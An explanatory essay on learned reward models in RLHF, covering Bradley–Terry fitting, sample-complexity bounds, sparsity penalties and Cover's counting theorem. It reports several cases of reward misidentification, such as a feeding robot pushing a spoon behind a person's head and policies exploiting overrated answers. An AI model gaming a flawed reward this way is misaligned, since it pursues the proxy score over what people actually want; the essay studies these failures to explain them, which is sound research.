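# The curse of dimensionality in learned reward models: how extra features leave many objectives compatible with the same data

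## Learning a reward from comparisons

A reward model is a function that takes an outcome, such as a robot's movement or a chatbot's answer, and returns a number meant to reflect how much people would like it. Engineers fit the function to human judgements and then train an AI system to score highly on it. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it was central to the success of ChatGPT. Its weak point is the fitting, because people supply a limited number of judgements while the function can draw on thousands of properties of each outcome, so many different functions may agree with every judgement.

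### Why learn the reward at all

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to get more of it. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but most tasks have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A programmer would have to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how. The programmer could write a rough formula, but a system that maximises it often earns a high reward without doing what the programmer wanted.

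A program could instead infer the reward by watching someone do the task. This works only if someone can do the task, and nobody can easily demonstrate how to steer a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. People can still recognise a good performance, but they can't watch all of the training, because reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. So people judge a small part, a computer fits a function to their judgments, and the function scores the rest. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the system did.

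When a program can check the answer, as with many maths and coding problems, developers now often use the checker as the reward instead of learning one from comparisons. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) treat such checkers as a complement to learned rewards, because checkers usually measure quality narrowly and leave out things like tone and helpfulness.

### What one comparison looks like

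Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of video clips of a simulated robot, each clip one to two seconds long. The viewer picked the better clip, called the two equal, or said they couldn't be compared, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. A typical answer took three to five seconds. With 900 answers, given in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do backflips and land upright each time.

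For a chatbot, a comparison is one prompt with two answers. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people in 75 countries. Someone asked whether the chatbot knew who the South African president was. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. It had the right name, but it was also more cautious and much longer, so no one can tell from the label alone which of these differences led the person to prefer it.

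Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained scores, which is a reason to ask them for comparisons instead. In synthetic tests, comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Comparisons are still noisy. When the researchers themselves picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. They agreed with hired labellers less often, 38% of the time when picking the most positive text and 46% when picking the best summary of a forum post.

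### From comparisons to a score

A method for turning such choices into scores therefore has to allow for people who sometimes pick the worse option. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each outcome a hidden score r and assumes that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

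P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so people should choose A about 73 times in 100. A gap of 3 raises this to about 95 in 100, and a gap of zero lowers it to 50. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' points to estimate who will win.

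Fitting uses the formula to find a reward function r from people's choices. The computer starts with some r and, for each comparison, calculates the probability of the person's actual choice under r. The penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. The computer then adjusts r to make the total penalty over all the comparisons as small as it can. Christiano and colleagues modified the formula by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is far better, and the plain formula treats such mistakes as nearly impossible.

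Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, because comparisons can only reveal differences in reward, not its level. This ambiguity is harmless, since adding the same constant to every score changes no ranking. The ambiguity is more serious when two functions fit the same comparisons but rank some other outcomes differently. These functions are different objectives, and a system trained on one may behave very differently from a system trained on the other.

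### Features, named and unnamed

The function r needs something to work from. A feature is any measurable property of an outcome that r can use. In the older style of reward learning, a designer lists the features and r is a weighted sum:

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here the x's are the values of the d features and the w's are their weights. The designer chooses the features, and the weights are learned from the comparisons. For a robot that clears the table after dinner, x₁ might be the number of plates still on the table, with a weight of −1, and x₂ the number of plates broken, with a weight of −10. A run that leaves two plates and breaks none scores −2. A run that clears everything but breaks one plate scores −10. With a gap of 8, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will almost always prefer the first run.

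Now suppose the designer adds two more features that the family doesn't care about, the colour of the tablecloth and the brightness of the room. The true reward, meaning the scoring that the reward model is supposed to recover, depends on the relevant features, plates and breakages, but not on the irrelevant ones, colour and brightness. Suppose also that someone filmed the robot's clumsy early runs at night and its better runs in the afternoon. Brightness is then a spurious feature, which is an irrelevant feature that correlates with the preference labels in the training data. A reward model that puts a large weight on brightness could predict the training comparisons very well, but a robot trained on it might turn on the lamps and leave the plates.

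Real feature lists contain many irrelevant entries. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulated two-jointed arm that has to reach a target. The reward model received 13 numbers, but the true reward depended on only five of them, three for the offset between fingertip and target and two for the torques at the joints. The other eight gave the angles and speeds of the joints and the position of the target. These are an ordinary part of describing the arm, but they have no direct bearing on what the user wants.

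A language model has no list of named features to inspect. It converts a text into vectors, layer by layer, and the vector at the end of the last layer summarizes the prompt and the answer together. To build a reward model, engineers remove the part of the network that predicts the next word and attach a linear scoring head, which multiplies each coordinate of the vector by a weight and adds up the results. This is the designer's weighted sum with coordinates in place of named features. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook updated into 2026, describes this design as the most common.

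However, the number of features is far larger. Liu and colleagues list 768 features for the smallest version of GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B, 8,192 for LLaMA 70B and 12,288 for GPT-3. Ziegler and colleagues had 1,280 features, which they fitted with 5,000 human comparisons for style tasks and 60,000 for summarisation.

Unlike the features on the designer's list, these features usually change during training. If the vector stayed fixed, fitting the head would be a logistic regression on the differences between two vectors, which is a well-understood problem. But training usually adjusts the network underneath too, so the features shift while their weights are being fitted. The coordinates also have no names, and politeness might be spread over hundreds of them. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, the single reward number reflects helpfulness and honesty, but also tone, format, length, the annotator's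 culture and the interface the annotator used.

### How a reward model trains a system

The policy is how the system acts or responds. For a chatbot, it is the probability of each possible answer to each prompt. Reinforcement learning changes the policy over many rounds. In each round, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Best-of-n selection leaves the policy unchanged. The chatbot writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Both methods search for high scores, so they will find answers the reward model overrates as well as good ones. Liu and colleagues point out that a larger n can make this worse because it gives the search more chances to find an overrated answer.

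Developers therefore usually hold the policy near its starting point. They do it with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policy on this modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the current policy, π₀ the policy before reinforcement learning, and β the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence.

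Ziegler and colleagues write that one purpose of the penalty is to stop the policy from moving too far from the range where r is valid. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) similarly describes the penalty as a way to keep the policy's output close to the samples the reward model was trained on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the penalty as a typical part of RLHF, and Lambert reports that most implementations use it as of 2026.

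The policy that maximises the modified reward gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β), so errors in r have an exponential effect on an answer's relative probability. If the reward model overrates an answer by one point and β is 0.5, that answer's probability rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4, relative to answers that the model scores correctly. An answer that was extremely unlikely at the start still needs a very high score to become common. The penalty therefore limits the effect of the reward model's errors on the policy without correcting them.

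Optimising even a restrained policy changes the outcomes it produces, so they differ from those the reward model was trained on. This difference is called distribution shift. Christiano and colleagues saw its effects in Pong when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. The system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. One remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes, though its value depends on the task. Ziegler and colleagues found that labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons 71% of the time for summaries of forum posts, but that fresh comparisons made almost no difference for the style tasks.

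### The argument in four premises

The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" in the 1950s while working on methods for planning sequences of decisions. Space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If each feature can take ten values, two features give 100 combinations and ten features give ten billion. A fixed amount of data therefore covers a smaller share of that space as features are added.

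Applied to reward models, the worry takes the form of an argument with four premises:

1. Each feature that a reward model can use increases the number of comparisons it needs.
2. With too few comparisons, many reward functions fit the data equally well.
3. These functions disagree about outcomes outside the data, which is where optimisation leads.
4. Some of the added features correlate with the labels by accident, and this steers the choice among the fitting functions towards a wrong one.

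In simulations by Tien and colleagues, a feeding robot had to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. The spoon approached from the front in nearly all the training runs. In those runs, the distance to the mouth and the signed gap (positive in front of the mouth, negative behind it) gave much the same information. The learned reward relied on the signed gap, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Deleting irrelevant features would not have prevented this failure, because the gap is relevant to the task.

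Any of the premises could be false, or true but too weak to matter. The data may vary in only a few directions, however many features there are. The reward functions that fit the data may disagree only about outcomes that no policy ever reaches, or the training procedure may tend to favour the right function anyway. Each premise therefore needs to be tested separately against theory and experiment, starting with how many more comparisons an added feature requires.

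## How many comparisons each added feature costs

The number of comparisons an extra feature requires depends on what engineers assume about the true reward. If they assume nothing, the reward model has to learn every combination of feature values separately. Six features with ten levels each make a million combinations. Sixty thousand comparisons, with two outcomes each, cover at most 120,000 of them, so the data give no information about the reward for at least 88% of the combinations.

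In practice, everyone assumes that judgments of some outcomes are evidence about others. If breaking one plate is bad, breaking two is probably bad as well, even if no one has judged a run with two broken plates. The weakest assumption that allows this inference is smoothness, which means that similar outcomes have similar rewards.

### If the reward is only smooth

Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, worked out how much smoothness helps. Take an unknown function of d features that has s derivatives (a larger s means a smoother function), and n noisy measurements of it. Under some regularity conditions, the best possible method has a squared error of order

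n^(−2s/(2s+d))

"Of order" means that the formula omits constants, so it shows how fast the error shrinks but not how large it is. To halve the squared error, n must grow by a factor of 2^((2s+d)/(2s)). With s = 1, that is about 2.8 times as much data for one feature, 64 times for ten and 2,048 times for twenty. Each added feature multiplies the factor by about 1.4. So for arbitrary smooth rewards, the first premise is true in its strong, exponential form.

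Stone's result is for numerical measurements. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for deep networks trained on comparisons. The exponent in its bound on the squared error is half of Stone's, so the factor by which the data must grow to halve the bound is squared. With s = 1, that factor is about 4,096 for ten features and 4.2 million for twenty. But the bound is an upper limit on the error, and a better proof might lower it, so it doesn't show that learning from comparisons really needs this much data.

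*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) bounds the error of a network whose input is a language model embedding, the vector that summarises the prompt and the answer. In this bound, d is the number of coordinates in the vector, which is 768 for the smallest GPT-2. At that size, if both of the bound's regularity constants equal 1, halving the bound would multiply the number of comparisons needed by a number with 116 digits. Reward models trained on a few thousand comparisons predict people's choices well above chance, so the rewards they learn must be far simpler than the worst case the bound covers.

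Features also make learning possible. Sun and colleagues point out that the original Bradley–Terry method, which gives every item its own score, needs on the order of N log N comparisons to rank N items. One public chatbot ranking easily met this requirement, with more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models. A reward-model dataset typically has only N/2 comparisons for N answers, because each answer appears once. A label on one answer can inform the score of another only through the features they share, so a reward model with no features, though very easy to train, couldn't score a new answer.

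### If the reward is a weighted sum

The weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d is a much stronger assumption than smoothness, because each feature has a single weight that applies everywhere. Under this assumption, the best achievable squared error from n comparisons is of order d/n. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) credits this result to earlier work. Roughly, n comparisons determine each weight with a squared error of about 1/n, and the errors for d weights add up to d/n. Doubling the number of features therefore doubles the number of comparisons needed for the same error. Halving the squared error also doubles the comparisons needed, for any number of features.

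Learning a good policy may take more comparisons than learning an accurate reward alone. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) shows that on the order of d²/ε² comparisons are enough to guarantee a policy whose true reward is within ε of the best. Doubling the number of features, d, quadruples that number. Fewer comparisons may be enough, and the guarantee applies when an algorithm picks the pairs to cover the feature space.

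If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the number of comparisons needed grows linearly or quadratically with the number of features instead of exponentially. A language model with 12,288 features would still need many times as many comparisons as a robot with 13.

### If only a few features matter

Yao and colleagues therefore add another assumption, called sparsity: only k of the d weights differ from zero. They give the example of someone choosing a smartphone, who may care about the price, the camera and the design of the interface but not about where the factory is. The person doesn't have to say which features matter, and no designer has to delete the others by hand. With sparsity, the best achievable squared error is of order

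k log(d/k) / n

The k in front comes from estimating k weights, and the logarithm comes from finding out which k features those weights belong to. There are a huge number of possible sets of k features, but the number of comparisons needed to tell them apart grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets.

For d = 2,048 and k = 100, k log(d/k) is about 302 (with natural logarithms), so the linear rate is about 6.8 times as large as the sparse one. For k = 10, k log(d/k) is about 53, and the linear rate is about 38 times as large. Under the sparse rate, adding irrelevant features also requires few extra comparisons. With k fixed at 10, going from 1,024 features to 2,048 raises the number of comparisons by about 15%, while the linear rate would double it.

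These ratios omit the constants, which are large. If the weights, the feature differences and the noise all have a scale of one, Yao and colleagues' upper bound on the squared error for k = 100 is about 1,279 × 302 / n. The squared error can't exceed 4 in that setting, so the bound is informative only above roughly 97,000 comparisons. Methods often do much better than their worst-case bounds, so the formula is a poor guide to how many labels a particular project should buy.

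The bound also applies to a method that tries every set of k features and keeps the one that fits best. Nobody can run this method for k = 10 and d = 2,048, because there are about 3.5 × 10²⁶ sets to try. The practical substitute is to fit all the weights at once with a penalty on their size.

### Why the choice of penalty matters

Two common penalties on a reward model's weights are the l1 penalty, λ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), and the l2 penalty, λ(w₁² + … + w_d²), where λ sets the strength. A model that puts a weight of 1 on one feature and a model that puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 features both have an l2 penalty of λ, but their l1 penalties are λ and 10λ respectively. An l1 penalty therefore favours models that use few features, and it usually sets many weights to exactly zero.

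*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) studied how irrelevant features affect the number of training examples needed for logistic regression, which is also used to fit a weighted-sum reward to comparisons. With an l1 penalty, that number grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features, while with an l2 penalty it grows at least linearly in the worst case, even if just one feature is relevant.

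Rotating all the data leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, so l2-penalised regression makes the same predictions before and after a rotation. But a rule that depended on one feature before the rotation may depend on a mixture of all of them afterwards. Because the method predicts equally well in both cases, it can't benefit when only one feature matters. Ng proved the linear lower bound for every method with this symmetry, including neural networks that start from suitably random weights. The proof covers fitting an l2-penalised scoring head on fixed features, but not training a whole reward model that starts from a pretrained language model, as reward models usually do.

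Ng also compared the two penalties experimentally, using 100 training examples, one relevant feature and up to 1,000 features in total. As the number of features grew, the error with the l1 penalty stayed low, while the error with the l2 penalty quickly approached 50%, which is no better than guessing. The l1 penalty also did better when three features were relevant, and when every feature had some relevance but that relevance decreased exponentially from one feature to the next.

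Yao and colleagues proved two guarantees for preference learning with an l1 penalty. The weaker one requires little beyond sparsity and gives a squared error of order √(k log d / n), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The stronger one gives k log d / n, which is close to the best possible rate. It requires the restricted eigenvalue condition, which roughly means that the comparisons must vary enough along every direction dominated by a few features.

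Two features that always move together violate this condition. If longer answers in the data are always more cautious too, a model can shift weight from caution to length without changing any prediction. The l1 penalty doesn't help choose between them, since moving all the weight from one to the other leaves it unchanged. The stronger guarantee therefore doesn't apply in the situation the fourth premise describes, where an irrelevant feature closely tracks a relevant one.

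### Does sparsity help with language models?

A reward that depends only on politeness may not be sparse in an embedding's coordinates. If politeness is spread over hundreds of them, the reward has hundreds of nonzero weights.

Yao and colleagues tested the l1 penalty on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model with 2,048 features. They froze the network and trained only the scoring head, using between 800 and 3,200 comparisons from two public datasets, rm-static and SHP. The penalty improved accuracy on held-out comparisons by at least 3 percentage points. On rm-static, the fitted head used about 92 features (4.5%) with 800 comparisons and about 154 (7.5%) with 3,200. The results on SHP were similar.

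With the whole network trained on rm-static, the penalty improved accuracy by only 0.9 points for both Llama-3.2-1B and the smaller Pythia-70M. This figure is the peak of a curve fitted to accuracy at different penalty strengths, so it may be slightly optimistic. A smaller gain makes sense because full training can reshape the features themselves, so a penalty that selects among them is less useful.

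These results support using a penalty more than they support sparsity, because the baseline had no penalty. By Cover's counting theorem, an unpenalised head with 2,048 features can fit almost any pattern of labels on 800 comparisons, including mistakes, so an l2 penalty might have helped as well. The number of coordinates in use also rose by about two thirds when the data quadrupled, whereas one might expect it to level off if people's preferences depended on a small, fixed set. Yao and colleagues' simulations are clearer evidence because they knew the true reward. With 100 features, the l1 penalty beat the unpenalised fit by the most when few features were relevant and comparisons were scarce.

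### Directions in which the comparisons don't vary

The d/n and k log(d/k)/n rates both depend on a particular definition of error. Yao and colleagues take the gap in reward that the model predicts for each training pair, subtract the true gap, square the result and average over the pairs:

error = (1/n) Σᵢ [ (ŵ − w) · (x_A,i − x_B,i) ]²

Here ŵ is the vector of learned weights, w the vector of true weights, and x_A,i and x_B,i the features of the two outcomes in pair i. If the tablecloth was white in every run of the table-clearing robot, colour contributes zero to every difference, and the error is the same whether the model gives colour a weight of 0 or 1,000. Yao and colleagues' lower bound therefore depends on the number of independent directions in which the pairs differ, not on d itself.

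With 800 comparisons and 2,048 features, the pairs can differ in at most 800 directions, which leaves at least 1,248 without data. A reward model can therefore have a small error and still be badly wrong in most of the feature space. Liu and colleagues write in their survey that comparisons can identify only the directions of the weights that affect reward differences.

The exception is when the true reward is sparse and the restricted eigenvalue condition holds. Yao and colleagues' stronger theorem then also bounds the error in the weights, so the model will be roughly right even in directions without data. The sparsity assumption substitutes for the missing comparisons. If it is false, the guarantee no longer holds, and this may not be detectable from the training data.

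### Margin and connectivity

The number of features and comparisons also doesn't show which pairs people compared. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that two properties of the pairs govern how much data a reward model needs.

The margin of a pair is the difference between the true rewards of its two outcomes. If the margin is 3, the model's estimate of the difference can be off by 2 and the model will still rank the pair correctly. If the margin is 0.1, a much smaller error may reverse the order.

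Connectivity measures how well the training pairs can tell candidate reward functions apart on the outcomes that matter later. For two candidates f and g, it uses the ratio

(average squared difference between f's and g's reward gaps on the training pairs) / (variance of f − g on the test outcomes)

and connectivity is the smallest such ratio over all pairs of candidates. If two candidates predict the same gaps on every training pair but disagree on the test outcomes, the connectivity is zero. For a weighted-sum reward, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, or in other words the variation in the direction that the comparisons cover worst. This is the quantity missing from the d/n rate.

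Pukdee and colleagues combine the two in a bound on accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly. For any threshold t,

accuracy ≥ P(margin ≥ t) − D · C / (t² × connectivity)

where D is a constant and C measures the complexity of the set of candidates relative to the amount of data. C typically falls in proportion to 1/√n, so if connectivity halves, it takes about four times as many comparisons to make up for it. An extra feature enlarges the set of candidates, and the smallest ratio over a larger set can only be the same or lower. A feature that hardly varies in the training pairs but varies a lot in the test outcomes can bring connectivity close to zero by itself. That one feature may cost more than a hundred well-covered ones.

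In simulations with a known reward, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing pairs to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large. Pukdee and colleagues then trained linear scoring heads on the frozen features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets. They tested all the heads on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, with new labels from another reward model.

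| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Every row used the same features and number of comparisons, but accuracy varied by eight points. SHP had the smallest margins but scored higher than the two safety-focused datasets, whose pairs covered the test outcomes less well. But four datasets are too few to establish a general rule, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. UltraFeedback also had an advantage because it matched the test data.

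Luo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about margins by bounding regret, the reward lost by choosing the action that the model ranks highest. With no assumption about margins, halving the bound on regret requires cutting the reward model's squared error by a factor of eight. If the best action nearly always wins by a clear margin, a factor close to two is enough. In their simulations with ten features and about 16,000 training comparisons, regret rose as they replaced more of the clear preferences with nearly even ones.

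Collecting only pairs with large margins can lower connectivity. A common way to build a dataset is to generate N answers, pick the best one, and pair it with one of the others. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) found that a larger N widens the margins but concentrates the chosen answers near the top, so the data contain few comparisons between middling answers. They recommend a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller N when generating answers is the bottleneck.

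### Why large networks learn from modest data

Reward models with thousands of features work, which is an obvious objection to the first premise. Ziegler and colleagues fitted 1,280 features with 5,000 comparisons, and the heads in the table above reached 74% to 82% accuracy with 10,000 comparisons. Results like these would be hard to explain if every feature required its full number of extra comparisons.

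Part of the explanation is that the features don't vary independently. In a set of chatbot answers, length, number of paragraphs and number of sentences mostly rise and fall together, so three features may amount to little more than one direction. Statisticians count such directions with the effective dimension. *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, a paper on models that train on their own judgements, gives the version that goes with an l2 penalty of strength λ:

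d_eff(λ) = Σᵢ vᵢ / (vᵢ + λ)

where vᵢ is the variance of the features along the i-th principal direction of the data. A direction with a variance far above λ counts as nearly one, and a direction with a variance far below λ counts as nearly zero. Suppose 20 of 2,048 directions have a variance of 1 and the rest have a variance of 0.00001. With λ = 0.01, the effective dimension is about 22. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses this quantity in place of d in an error bound, and it can never exceed d.

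This also qualifies Ng's result about l2 penalties. The number of comparisons needed grows linearly with the number of irrelevant features in the worst case, when those features vary as much as the relevant one. If the data barely vary along the irrelevant directions, an l2 penalty keeps their weights close to zero with little extra data. Whether the effective dimension of a real reward model is closer to 20 or to 2,000 depends on the network, the prompts and the value of λ, and has to be measured.

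The reward may also be simpler than the list of features suggests. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, studied a reward that depends on a single hidden direction, which can be any mixture of the d features. They assumed normally distributed features and noisy numerical scores instead of comparisons. A two-layer network can find the direction with a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to d in the easier cases and as a higher power of d in the harder ones, which is much slower than the exponential growth for arbitrary smooth functions. But irrelevant features still increase the number of samples needed. Ng's lower bound gives a reason to expect this, since a network that starts from random weights has no initial information about the direction.

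So the first premise holds, but the number of extra comparisons needed per feature ranges from exponentially many to almost none. The features that need the fewest do so because the data barely vary along them, which also means the model learns very little about them. An l2 penalty sets their weights near zero whether or not people care about them. If no plate ever broke during training, breakages would add nothing to the effective dimension, and the reward model would give them almost no weight.

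That does no harm until distribution shift brings outcomes unlike those in the original data. Higuchi and colleagues note that a small prediction error on the original data doesn't by itself guarantee that the optimised policy has high value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes the same weakness in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. The comparisons cover a tiny fraction of all possible prompts and answers, so some changes to the policy don't change the training loss.

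Tien and colleagues' feeding robot had this problem with just two features. In the training data, the distance to the mouth and the signed gap varied almost together, so their effective dimension was close to one. They no longer do so behind the mouth, which is where the trained robot took the spoon.

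## Counting the reward functions that fit the same comparisons

The feeding robot's training data fit at least two different rewards. According to the second premise, this is normal when comparisons are scarce. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a theorem from the 1960s lets us test the premise exactly.

### Each answer rules out some weights

Suppose the reward for the robot that clears the table has two features. Let a be the penalty for each plate left on the table and b the penalty for each plate broken. If someone prefers a run that leaves two plates to a run that breaks one, a reward fits that preference only if b is more than 2a. If the same person would rather have one broken plate than fifteen plates left on the table, b must also be less than 15a. Rewards in which breaking a plate is three, ten or fourteen times as bad as leaving one all fit both preferences.

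In general, a weighted sum with weights w fits a preference for A over B if

w · (x_A − x_B) > 0

where x_A and x_B are the features of the two outcomes. The weights with w · (x_A − x_B) = 0 form a flat boundary through the origin, which is a line when there are two features and a hyperplane when there are more. The answer keeps the weights on one side of the boundary and rules out the rest. After several answers, the weights that remain form a cone, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes which outcome scores higher. With two features the cone is a wedge, like a slice of an endless pie.

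Some answers don't shrink the cone. Under every reward in the wedge above, leaving one plate is better than breaking one, so hearing this from the person rules out nothing. Choosing between leaving five plates and breaking one is an ambiguous comparison, because the better choice depends on which fitting reward is used. If breaking a plate is three times as bad as leaving one, the robot should break it, and if it is ten times as bad, the robot should leave the five. Either answer from the person would cut the wedge along the line b = 5a.

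After any finite number of error-free answers, infinitely many reward functions remain inside the cone, so counting them is pointless. Adding a feature never removes any of them, because each still fits when the new feature has a weight of zero. One can instead count how many sets of answers a weighted sum could fit, and how many new comparisons would be ambiguous.

### Cover's theorem

The information theorist Thomas Cover studied devices that sort points into two classes in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), and published the better-known version of the work in 1965. The same mathematics applies to comparisons if each point is the difference between the features of two outcomes and its class is the outcome the person chose.

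With n comparisons there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of answers. The number that a weighted sum of d features can fit is

C(n, d) = 2 × [ binom(n−1, 0) + binom(n−1, 1) + … + binom(n−1, d−1) ]

where binom(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. The formula requires the comparisons to be in general position, which means that no d of the difference vectors are linearly dependent.

The proof is short. The n boundaries divide the space of weights into regions, and all the weights in one region give the same pattern of answers, so counting patterns means counting regions. Now add another boundary. It has one dimension fewer than the whole space, and the old boundaries cut it into C(n, d−1) pieces. Each piece splits one old region in two. Therefore

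C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1)

and applying this rule repeatedly gives the formula. Cover notes that several people had proved the result before, using versions of an argument by the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli.

The proof also shows how often a new comparison is ambiguous. The comparison is ambiguous if its boundary passes through the region that fits the answers so far, and it passes through C(n, d−1) of the C(n, d) regions. If every pattern that a weighted sum can fit is equally likely, the probability of ambiguity is

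C(n, d−1) / C(n, d)

For ten comparisons there are 1,024 patterns of answers.

| Features | Patterns that a weighted sum can fit | Of these, patterns that leave a new comparison ambiguous | Probability of ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 512 | 260 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,022 | 0.998 |

With two features, each comparison corresponds to a line through the origin in the plane of possible weights. Ten such lines cut the plane into 20 wedges, and an eleventh passes through only two of them, so in the other 18 the first ten answers already settle the eleventh. With ten features, a weighted sum can fit any answers to ten comparisons, even random ones. A perfect fit is then no evidence that the model has learned anything, and the ten answers almost never settle an eleventh.

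### From ten comparisons to a thousand

The share of patterns that a weighted sum can fit, C(n, d)/2ⁿ, equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. It is therefore exactly one half when n = 2d, and for large n it changes quickly near that point. By the approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of university notes, a model with 475 features can fit about 6% of the patterns for 1,000 comparisons, while a model with 525 features can fit about 94%.

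The probability of ambiguity falls much more slowly. Cover showed that when n and d are both large, it depends only on their ratio:

- if n/d is at most 2, the probability is 1
- if n/d is more than 2, the probability is 1 / (n/d − 1)

For 1,000 comparisons, this gives about 5% with 50 features, 33% with 250 and 100% with 500. The exact formula gives nearly the same values for 50 and 250 features, but 95% for 500, because it approaches the limit slowly at that point.

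With 250 features, if people answered at random, the chance that a weighted sum could fit all 1,000 answers would be less than one in 10⁵⁰. A perfect fit would therefore be overwhelming evidence that the answers follow some rule, but a third of new comparisons would still be ambiguous. Cover pointed out this gap and concluded that it takes a relatively large number of examples to settle new cases.

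Reducing ambiguity to 5% takes 21 comparisons per feature, and reducing it to 1% takes 101. For a scoring head on a frozen network with 4,096 features, that is about 86,000 and 414,000 comparisons. When n is much larger than d, the probability is close to d/n, so doubling the features doubles the comparisons needed to keep ambiguity the same. The squared error of a weighted sum follows the same linear pattern.

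The theorem also covers nonlinear rewards, as long as they are weighted sums of fixed functions of the original features. Tien and colleagues' simulated arm had 13 inputs. If the reward can also use their squares and pairwise products, it has 104 features, and the point at which half the patterns fit moves from 26 comparisons to 208. Adding all the cubic terms moves it to 1,118. The theorem doesn't cover a network whose features change during training, because its functions aren't fixed.

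### When the assumptions fail

Real labels contain mistakes. Suppose 10% of 1,000 answers are wrong and the model has 1,000 features. A weighted sum can still fit every answer, including the wrong ones, but the true weights lie outside the cone. With 50 features, almost certainly no weighted sum fits every answer, so the cone is empty. The rival objectives are then the reward functions that fit nearly as well as the best one. They still become more varied with more features or fewer comparisons, but Cover's formula no longer measures that variety.

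The general position assumption often fails too, because real data tend to vary in fewer directions than there are features. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends Cover's results to such data. In the simplest case, all the difference vectors lie in a flat subspace with s dimensions, and s replaces d in every formula. If 1,000 comparisons of outcomes with 500 features vary in only 50 directions, about 5% of new comparisons within those directions are ambiguous instead of 95%.

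But a new comparison is always ambiguous if its two options differ in a direction in which no training pair differed, however many comparisons people have already made. Any weight in that direction fits the training pairs, including one large enough to reverse the new prediction. If no plate broke in any of the training runs, comparing those runs cannot show whether the robot should break a plate to finish sooner.

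Curved data are harder to simplify. Suppose chatbot answers differ only in length, but the features include the length, its square and its logarithm. The answers have one degree of freedom, yet they trace a curve that spans all three feature dimensions. Häberle and Bölcskei found that the number of directions the data span is what matters for such sets, and here it is three.

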